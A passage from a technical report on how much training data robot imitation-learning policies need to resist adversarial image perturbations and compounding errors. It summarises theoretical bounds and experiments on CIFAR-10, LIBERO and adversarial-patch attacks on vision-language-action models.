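where $g'$ is again standard Gaussian noise. The classifier then outputs the sign of the weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$. With a single training example, the sum for a new positive input $\theta^* + \sigma h$ is

$$\langle \theta^* + \sigma g',\; \theta^* + \sigma h\rangle = d + \sigma\langle g',\theta^*\rangle + \sigma\langle\theta^*,h\rangle + \sigma^2\langle g',h\rangle.$$

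The signal is $d$. The two middle terms are typically of size $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and the last term is typically of size $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$. If $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$, the middle terms become negligible beside $d$ in high dimensions, while the last term has a typical size of $c^2 d$, a fixed fraction of the signal. For a small enough $c$, the classifier is right at least 99% of the time. One example is enough because its noise is independent of the noise in the new input, so the products of the two mostly cancel when summed.

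### What an attacker does to the same classifier

Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The best attack is the same as for the linear policy described earlier, and it lowers the sum by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

After one example, most of each weight is noise. The noise does little harm on ordinary inputs, where the errors cancel, but an attacker can exploit a noisy weight as easily as a meaningful one. The attack lowers the sum by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d$, while the signal is only $d$, so it succeeds once $\varepsilon$ is somewhat larger than $1/\sigma$, a threshold that shrinks as the image grows.

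Training on $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker can then lower the sum by at most about $\varepsilon d\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. For small $\varepsilon$, this drops below $d$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, robust accuracy requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for budgets up to one quarter of the typical signal.

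For example, when $d = 21{,}168$, the size of an 84-by-84 colour image, and the noise level is 7.85, one training example gives an error rate of about 1%. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, about 3% of the noise already present in each coordinate, raises the error to about 91%, while random changes of the same size would leave it at about 1%. With eight training examples, the error under attack falls to about 0.5%.

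The square root of 21,168 is about 145, which roughly indicates how far the number of examples needed can rise above one for an image of this size. It does not predict how many demonstrations a robot needs. Eight examples were enough in the worked case because the requirement also depends on the noise and the attacker's budget. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with image size. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples $d$ and, if the noise stays at the same multiple of $d^{1/4}$, doubles the number of examples needed.

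### Why a better algorithm would not help

Averaging is a crude rule, and a cleverer one might need less data. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out, apart from a logarithmic factor. They draw $\theta^*$ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution and set $\sigma$ to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. If

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

where $c_2$ is a constant, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is practically a coin flip.

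The proof starts from what the training data reveal. Given $n$ examples, the remaining uncertainty about $\theta^*$ is a Gaussian distribution centred on

$$\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. On this evidence, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian centred on $\mu'$, and a new negative input comes from one with the same spread centred on $-\mu'$. The attacker subtracts $\mu'$ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and nothing in the training data can help a classifier to tell them apart.

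The attack is within budget only if no coordinate of $\mu'$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. When data are scarce, $\mu'$ stays close to zero because the examples contain little information about $\theta^*$. Its coordinates have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. Setting the largest coordinate equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n \approx \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$, which matches the bound above up to constants. With more examples, the largest coordinate exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the attack is over budget.

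This attacker needs the training examples but not the classifier's weights, and one perturbation per class works against every algorithm trained on those examples. Scarce data alone can therefore produce universal perturbations that transfer between algorithms. This may explain the transfer Kalra and colleagues measured between behaviour-cloning algorithms, though the theorem can't prove that it does.

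### What the theorem does not cover

A policy could need less data than this classifier, because it outputs continuous actions and a slightly wrong action often does no harm. But it could also need more, because a robot's errors can compound by taking it into states that its demonstrations never covered, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next.

Schmidt and colleagues show with a second model that the gap also depends on how the inputs are distributed. In this model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is on the order of $d^{-1/4}$. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, while a linear classifier needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to withstand the larger of the perturbations that a linear classifier can withstand at all. But a classifier that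 first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example.

Real images showed the same contrast. Adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the data needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Images from a robot's camera are more like the photographs, so thresholding probably wouldn't reduce the data a policy needs to become robust.

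Prior knowledge could also reduce the number of examples needed, because the bound assumes an algorithm that has to cope with almost any $\theta^*$. A pretrained visual encoder might supply some of that knowledge. Properties of a dataset other than its size matter too. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found that robustness is easier to achieve when inputs have fewer dimensions, when examples of a class lie close together, and when different classes lie far apart. Adversarial examples tend to occur where training data are sparse, which supports the idea that coverage matters. However, most of the experiments used only images, and most of the theory used distributions about as simple as the two above.

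For robot training, the most important limitation is that the lower bound only shows that robustness is impossible below a certain number of examples. It doesn't show that ordinary training becomes robust above that number. Ordinary training does become robust in the Gaussian model, because the averaging rule converges on $\theta^*$, which is the best classifier both with and without an attacker. Image classifiers are the best test of whether neural networks behave the same way, because researchers have trained them on very large datasets, with and without adversarial training.

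### Extra images help only some classifiers

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The usual robustness test for this dataset lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, about half the change that Kalra and colleagues allowed. The network fit the training images even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones. The large gap between training and test performance under attack suggests a shortage of data.

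In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) therefore added 500,000 images from a much larger collection and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. They trained a network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when a small perturbation changes its predictions. As a control, they trained another network in the ordinary way on the same enlarged dataset. The table compares these results with earlier ones on the original images. Its first row comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on a standard set of strong attacks.

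| Training | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50,000 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 550,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 50,000 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial | 550,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

With eleven times as many images, accuracy under attack rose by seven percentage points for adversarial training and stayed at zero for ordinary training. The networks and attacks differ slightly between rows, but not enough to explain the pattern. On RobustBench, where every model faces the same attacks, the two adversarially trained networks score 53.1% and 59.5%. The extra data also restored some of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

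Most of the benefit of extra data came from the images rather than their labels. On a dataset of house numbers, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained between 4 and 10 percentage points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. In robotics the label is an expert's action, which is usually the expensive part to collect. Images without actions might therefore also be useful if an existing policy could label them accurately, but these experiments did not involve robots.

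Irrelevant data increase the number of inputs needed, however. Carmon and colleagues find that in the Gaussian model, if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs is relevant to the task, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. When half the data are irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many inputs in total.

### Generated images

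The extra data can be generated. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and used it to produce 100 million more. They labelled these with an ordinary classifier, and adversarial training on the real and generated images together reached 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier model that used no outside data. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points even when the added images were just blurred shapes, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class and making up 20% of each training batch.

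The generator was trained only on the original images, so it could not add information about the world. The theorem's sample count refers to independent examples, and there were still only 50,000 of those. The nine-point gain therefore suggests that part of the problem on CIFAR-10 was that training had extracted too little from the original images.

Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images must be varied and must also complement the original set. Common augmentations, such as blending two images or blanking out a patch, produce images that closely resemble existing ones, and earlier attempts to combine these augmentations with adversarial training had failed. The researchers also derive conditions under which generated data are sufficient for an idealised network with unlimited capacity. The labels must be accurate, and the generator must be able to produce the full range of realistic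 images without producing any that already fool the labelling classifier.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained networks of many sizes adversarially on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

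where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted exponents. The terms $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the generated images, and $E'$ remains however large the network and dataset become. Their best model, trained on 300 million distinct generated images, reached 73.7%, which is the highest figure on RobustBench. The fitted curve levels off near 90%. By their estimate, getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

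Part of that ceiling comes from the test itself, because the attack altered some images so much that they no longer showed the labeled object. Three members of the research team looked at the attacked images that had fooled the best model, and their answers implied a human accuracy of about 90% on the whole test set. The best network still scored more than 16 percentage points below that, on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

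The gains from generated data may also be smaller than they look. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large generated datasets contain images very similar to those in the test set, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on the most similar 1% of the generated images could give robustness comparable to training on all of them. This suggests that robustness depends mainly on how densely the training data cover the inputs the network will meet. Similarity between training and test images is a flaw in a benchmark, but it might matter less for a robot that works at one bench with a fixed set of objects, because its future camera images will resemble its past ones.

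### Ordinary training on billions of images

In the experiments with generated data, the networks were also trained on attacked images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared how often altered images fooled 36 published vision models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Each tenfold increase in data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and when the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the failure rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 0.46 points. With that smaller data effect, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the failure rate by only about two points.

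The study altered images with colour shifts, overlaid geometric masks, pasted objects, common image corruptions and changes of artistic style, none of which used a model's gradients, although its title refers to adversarial robustness. In this report's terms, most of the study concerns robustness to natural variation, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to later work. The models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of adding data to one model. Data quality seems to matter a good deal. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and failed on 10.3% of the altered ones, while two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

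### How scarce robot data is

If 50,000 photographs are too few for robust training on CIFAR-10, robot policies are probably much worse off. Each 84-by-84 image in Kalra and colleagues' experiments consists of about seven times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. A demonstration contains many frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it provides far fewer independent examples than frames.

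The pretraining data for VLA models are far larger, but developers usually fine-tune these models on a small set of demonstrations from the setting where the robot will work. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, measured how success depends on the size of that set. They fine-tuned six models by behaviour cloning on LIBERO: $\pi_0$, its successor $\pi_{0.5}$, and four versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. The Spatial suite has 432 demonstrations for its ten tasks. The budgets in the table are for the whole suite, so 50 demonstrations means about five per task.

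| Model | 10 demonstrations | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | All 432 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 9% | 36% | 63% | 98% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 49% | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 13% | 45% | 73% | 99% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 1% | 5% | 31% | 97% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1% | 28% | 61% | 97% |

These five models are within two percentage points of each other with all the data, but range from 31% to 94% with 50 demonstrations. The sixth, GR00T N1, reached 84% with the full set and has no result for 50 demonstrations. Each figure comes from the best of several checkpoints, each tested on 400 simulated episodes, so all the figures are slightly too high.

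A shortage of demonstrations hurts more on the multi-step tasks of the Long suite. With 25 demonstrations, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 2% of episodes and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 64%. With 100, they reached 50% and 87%. The two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining, so pretraining data can evidently replace many demonstrations of the task itself. This fits the Gaussian model's result about prior knowledge, at least for clean success. Newer models did not always need less data. On three of the four suites, GR00T N1.5 did better than both of its successors at every number of demonstrations tested.

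Chand and Villa Floran did not attack any of these policies, so their results cover only clean success. They show that a policy can have too little data even to operate undisturbed, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that robustness would require still more. But GR00T N1.6's improvement from 31% to 97% with the full dataset is not evidence that it became any harder to attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 550,000 images classified 96% of clean images correctly but no attacked ones.

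## How small errors grow when recovery data is missing

A robot's mistakes carry over from one step to the next, unlike those of the classifier in Schmidt and colleagues' proof. A slightly wrong action leaves the arm slightly off the path a demonstrator would have taken. The policy has less relevant data there, so its next action is likely to be worse. This growth, called compounding error, can affect policies that take only a few joint positions as input as well as those that take large images. It is worst when the demonstrations contain few examples of getting back on course.

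Demonstrations of recovery are rare. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used dataset of robot demonstrations, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes and corrections in 16.58%. They define a recovery as the robot returning to the kind of state it had passed through earlier, from which it can try again, and a correction as the robot continuing from the bad state to complete the current step.

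### Growth and decay in one dimension

Let $x_t$ be the robot's offset from the demonstrated path at step $t$, and suppose every step multiplies it by a fixed number $a$, so that $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$. If $a = 1.2$, an initial error of 0.01 grows to $0.01 \times 1.2^{20} \approx 0.38$ after 20 steps. If $a = 0.8$, it shrinks to about 0.0001. A real policy also makes a fresh error at each step. If each fresh error adds 0.01 in the same direction, the offset reaches about 2.25 after 20 steps when $a = 1.2$, but never exceeds 0.05 when $a = 0.8$.

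The growth factor $a$ depends partly on the policy. Suppose that the robot's offset $x$ from the path grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without correction, and that the expert responds with the action $-0.4x$, which reduces the factor to 0.8. If the expert never leaves the path, every recording has an offset of zero and an action of zero. A policy that always outputs zero fits these recordings perfectly, but it lets any offset grow by 20% per step. A policy that outputs $+0.4x$ fits them equally well, but it makes any offset grow by 60% per step. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because none of them would contain the expert's response to an offset.

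### From quadratic to exponential growth

Compounding error is milder in tasks with finitely many states and actions. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain the standard bound with a policy that picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and never recovers from its first mistake. The expected number of steps lost grows roughly with $\epsilon H^2$, where $H$ is the length of the task. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy loses about 5 steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it visits.

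This argument fails for continuous actions. A policy that outputs a joint velocity almost never matches the expert exactly, so nearly every step counts as a mistake and the bound is uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially, even for robots that seem easy to control.

Their main theorem makes a strong stability assumption. Take any two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. For some constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

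$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

The effect of a different starting position or action fades exponentially. This has to hold both for the robot on its own and for the robot under the expert's control. The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, so their outputs and slopes don't change abruptly.

The theorem applies to learned policies that use only the current state, vary smoothly with it, and add at most random noise with the same distribution in every state. A smooth network trained by plain behaviour cloning is of this type. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of imitation problems in which some algorithm, given $n$ demonstrations, can reduce the error on the expert's own states to a constant times $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ set the difficulty of the learning problem. But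 for every algorithm that returns a policy of this type, at least one problem in the family has an expected extra cost, when the policy runs, of at least

$$C_2 \min\big\{\,1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\big\}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state, $M$ limits how fast the policy's slope changes, and $C_2$ is a constant. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for a 100-step task and about 17,000 for a 200-step task. The bound doubles with every 14 additional steps until it reaches its cap. If $\epsilon_n = 1/n$, offsetting each doubling requires twice as many demonstrations.

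The proof relies on dynamics that the demonstrations don't reveal. In a one-dimensional version, the offset follows $x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t$, where $\rho$ is now a growth factor such as 1.2 and the sign $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. An expert who knows the sign keeps the offset at zero, so the demonstrations look the same for either sign. If a learner responds with $u = kx$, the growth factor is $|1.2 + k|$ when the sign is positive and $|{-1.2} + k|$ when it is negative, and no choice of $k$ brings both below 1.2.

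The full construction is harder to dismiss because the robot would settle if the policy did nothing, but doing nothing fails to imitate the expert. A smooth policy that matches the expert in the directions the demonstrations cover makes one of two possible robots unstable in an uncovered direction. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this system, a cloned policy's error when controlling the robot rose during training while its validation loss fell, and random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

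This is a worst-case result, so it proves that such problems exist but says little about how common they are in practice. It also requires the learner to be ignorant of the dynamics, since a learner that knew them could consider only policies that keep the robot stable. If the robot is unstable without control, the result is harsher. The lower bound then grows as $2^H$ up to a cap, and it applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs, including those whose policies have a memory or choose at random. (The number of state dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of $H$ for this.)

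Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. After the first step, the states at each step must follow a smooth probability density that extends in every direction, with little probability near the edge of the region it covers. The bound on the policy's error in use then grows only in proportion to $H$, provided that the expert keeps the robot stable, the policy is smooth and its training error is small enough. In the one-dimensional example, demonstrations that reach offsets of 0.1 and −0.1 would include the actions −0.04 and 0.04, and a smooth policy that fits them has to learn the missing correction.

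### Longer action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Engineers were already using two techniques that seemed to reduce compounding error before much theory explained why. One is action chunking, in which the policy executes several predicted actions per observation. The other is exploratory data collection, which deliberately takes the expert off the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that the two work under different conditions.

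Chunking works if the robot is stable on its own. In the lower bound, the error grows because the policy reacts to an offset and makes it larger. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react, and the robot's own stability shrinks the offset. Zhang and colleagues show that, with long enough chunks, the total error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe stability and smoothness. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable on the model of the robot implied by its chunks, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

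To get this benefit, the robot has to execute the whole chunk. If the policy predicts eight actions but the robot executes only the first before querying the policy again, it still queries the policy at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the tool-hanging task from Robomimic, giving the policy exact positions instead of camera images. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while the number of actions the policy predicted mattered much less.

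Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs only a target position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives bounds on how much such a controller amplifies a cloned policy's errors. The bounds are tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones, so the setting with the lowest validation loss is not necessarily the safest. Without stability, chunking can make performance worse. Zhang and colleagues found that it ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

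For robots that are unstable on their own, the remedy has to change the data. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off course, so the recordings include the expert's responses. If half the runs have noise of size $\sigma$ and half have none, the policy's error when it controls the robot is at most on the order of $T/\sigma^2$ times its error on this mixture, where $T$ is the number of steps. The error therefore grows at most linearly with the length of the task, as it does with well-spread data, but the states no longer need to vary in every direction. The noise reaches the robot through its actions, as the policy's own errors do, so it moves the robot most in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

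If the dataset records the noisy actions, the policy learns to imitate the noise, which was catastrophic on HalfCheetah at a high noise level. The undisturbed runs matter because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear robot, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs would learn too little about the path it should follow. When the dataset recorded the expert's actions without the noise and included both disturbed and undisturbed runs, larger noise improved performance, up to a limit. The results on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid were about as good as those of older methods that collect several rounds of new data from the expert.

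The theory assumes a smooth expert, which is not strictly true of model predictive control. Random shaking may also be unsuitable for delicate manipulation, where a person can demonstrate recoveries deliberately. Hu and colleagues had operators watch a policy at work and take over when it was about to fail. The operator moved the robot back to a familiar state and then completed the current step, which ended the episode. With five hours of data, including ordinary demonstrations, a two-armed robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and policies, so the eighteenfold difference in data is only a rough comparison. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, recovery data was at least twice as efficient as additional ordinary demonstrations.

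### States that the robot cannot leave

These results concern the policy's own errors, and none of the experiments included an attack. But the stability inequality holds for any sequence of action errors, including the worst one. Suppose the robot and its learned policy are together stable, with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$. An attacker who can shift each action by at most 0.01 can then push the robot no more than 0.05 off course, while random shifts of that size would typically leave it about 0.017 off. A stable system would limit the damage to an amount proportional to the size of the action errors, but it would not stop an adversarial image from causing large errors.

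A robot may fail to recover after a disturbance ends, even without an adversary. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm was working normally again. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and found that adversarial perturbations of the camera image were especially harmful when they were early or frequent.

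A long disturbance does more damage than a short one. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adversary's disturbance is also worse than an ordinary one of the same size and length. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with EDPA, the patch that scrambles the visual encoder's output, covering about 5% of each camera image. With the patch in view throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a patch of random pixels, success was 80% and 95%, respectively.

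They then measured what happens when the patch is removed partway through the task. They count from the attack's onset, which is the first time the patch twice in a row distorts the policy's actions more than a random patch normally would. After a set number of further action chunks, they save the state of the simulation, remove the patch and let the same policy continue with clean images for the remaining steps. They count the robot as recovered if it still completes the task.

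The simulator's standard snapshot could not restore a saved state exactly because it left out the gripper's internal command, the latest observation and some variables that affect the position and appearance of fixtures. Without the gripper command, the first action after restoring could differ by 0.148 on the normalised scale, and without the fixture variables, some pixels could differ by up to 198 of 255 brightness levels. Wu and colleagues added the missing data and checked that a restored run reproduced every action in the original, so small restoration errors do not explain their results.

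The researchers compared the attack with several controls, each resumed at the same moment of the same episode. In one, the robot saw a random patch in the same place as the adversarial patch. In the "deviation-matched" control, the robot saw clean images, but the researchers shifted its actions in a random direction, drawn anew at each chunk. These shifts had the same average size as those the adversarial patch had caused. The "fixed-direction" control differed only in keeping one random direction for the whole episode, so the errors could not cancel each other. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot recovered.

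| Suite | Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction errors | Deviation-matched errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Long | 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Long | 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Long | 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
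| Goal | 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Goal | 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Undisturbed runs always succeeded, so the robot had enough steps left to finish. On LIBERO-Long, it recovered in 25 of 69 episodes after five chunks (two seconds) of attack, compared with 60 after fixed-direction errors and 62 after the other kind of added error. The gap between the attack and the fixed-direction errors was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The recovery rate was lower after the attack than after fixed-direction errors on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and equal on the remaining one.

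Missing coverage alone therefore does not explain the harm, because the added errors also took the robot away from the demonstrated path, and the policy brought it back in nearly nine cases out of ten. The persistence of the errors does not explain it either. The patch's errors pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next (average cosine similarity of 0.81 on LIBERO-Long, compared with 0.37 for a random patch), but the fixed-direction errors were even more persistent and did far less damage.

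The most likely interpretation is that the patch steers the robot towards states that are unusually hard to leave. EDPA does not aim for such states, since its objective contains no actions, and an attack designed to find them might do more damage. Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism, but the patch may cancel the policy's own corrections. In the one-dimensional example, the correction is $-0.4x$, so an error of $+0.4x$ cancels it exactly, and the offset again grows by 20% per step. If errors of the same size had random signs, the offset would still shrink by 20% per step on average.

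Coverage may still be part of the explanation. The controls match the size of the action errors but not how far the robot ends up from its path, and the adversarial runs may have ended further away or in states with less data nearby. If so, demonstrations from those states could help. No object left the workspace, and every failure came from running out of steps, so some of the robots might have finished with more time. On LIBERO-Long, the attacked robot spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene, compared with 3.9 under a random patch, but on LIBERO-Goal it made hardly any contact and recovery fell just as far.

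The original OpenVLA showed a similar gap in a test that used only the random patch as a control. Five chunks' worth of time after onset, it recovered in 3.0% of 33 episodes with the adversarial patch and 42.4% with the random one. OpenVLA shares its backbone with OpenVLA-OFT, so this result is weak evidence about other VLA models. All the experiments used one kind of patch, pasted digitally into simulated images.

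### Training a policy to recover under attack

Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of additional weights for OpenVLA-OFT. They collected states that the robot had reached one, two and five chunks after onset. On LIBERO-Long, they kept the 151 of 303 states from which the original policy succeeded if the patch was removed but failed if it stayed. They trained the adapter to produce, from the patched image, the action that the original policy would take from the clean one. They also included some ordinary expert data, which preserved its normal behaviour.

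The test used new patches, which stayed in view to the end, and switched on the adapter either one or five chunks after the attack began. It compared the adapter with three alternatives that had the same amount of training. Image augmentation trained the policy on expert images with altered colours and brightness. Offline adversarial fine-tuning pasted adversarial patches into the expert's images, so the policy never saw a state that an attack had produced. A simpler version of the adapter used only states from the shortest attacks. Success rates for the trained versions are averages over three training runs.

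| Training | Long, after 1 chunk | Long, after 5 chunks | Goal, after 1 chunk | Goal, after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Image augmentation | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Offline adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Adapter, shortest attacks only | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

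The recovery adapter raised success on LIBERO-Long from 7.7% to 47.4% when it started after one chunk, but only to 20.5% when it started after five. The delay of four chunks, or 1.6 seconds, removed more than half the benefit, and the other two methods that used adversarial patches lost about as much. None of the methods clearly reduced clean success, which stayed at 90% or above. Each figure comes from only 26 or 28 episodes per training run, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

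Image augmentation, which trains the policy on natural variation in the images, made no difference against the adversary in this test. Offline adversarial fine-tuning used only the expert's own states but did about as well as the recovery adapter. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from training the policy on adversarial images, and adding the states that an attack leads to brought no measurable gain.

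This does not settle whether recovery data can help against an attack, because the adapter had no new recoveries to learn from. The original policy supplied its target actions, and the selection rule removed every state from which that policy could not recover by itself. On LIBERO-Long, this excluded about two thirds of the states reached after five chunks. Teaching a policy to recover from those states would require demonstrations from an expert that can, which Wu and colleagues did not collect.

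## The case for training on planner-generated trajectories

A classical planner can generate demonstrations using only processor time, without the operator time that every human demonstration requires. Recent systems produce a simulated demonstration for a cent or two. Software builds the simulated scene, so the planner has an exact description of it, and the objects, lighting and camera can change between demonstrations. Planners therefore look like a cheap way to cover situations that human demonstrations miss.

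Training a network on planner data avoids two common drawbacks of running the planner itself once the robot is in use. Classical planners are often slow, and they need extensive knowledge of the robot's surroundings, according to *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). In training, the planner computes an action from the exact simulated state, and the network learns to produce the same action from the data the robot's own sensors will supply.

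### A proposal to reuse robotics code

Oezen (2023), in *Robot Skill Learning via Classical Robotics-Based Generated Datasets*, explicitly links planner data to adversarial robustness. Oezen describes it as well known that learned robot skills resist attacks poorly unless they are trained on a very large dataset, and proposes existing robotics code as an easy source of such data. Oezen gives no measurement to support the claim about attacks, and the experiment did not include an attack. The claim also suggests that a large dataset is enough to make a policy robust, which goes beyond Schmidt and colleagues' theorem and does not fit the CIFAR-10 results for ordinary training.

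Oezen tested whether a network could copy classical code at all, using TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. Two programs generated the data. The first mapped the room, drove to an object that it located by colour, and grasped it with MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning library. The second left out the driving, located the object by a printed marker, and also used MoveIt for the grasp. Oezen recorded ten different objects with each program.

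A recurrent network learned to predict the robot's next state from its current state, a colour image and a depth-like image. Training failed on the long recordings that included driving, because the loss did not fall far enough, but succeeded on the short recordings. Oezen tested the resulting policy with the object in five positions, three times each. The robot touched the object in all 15 trials but never grasped it.

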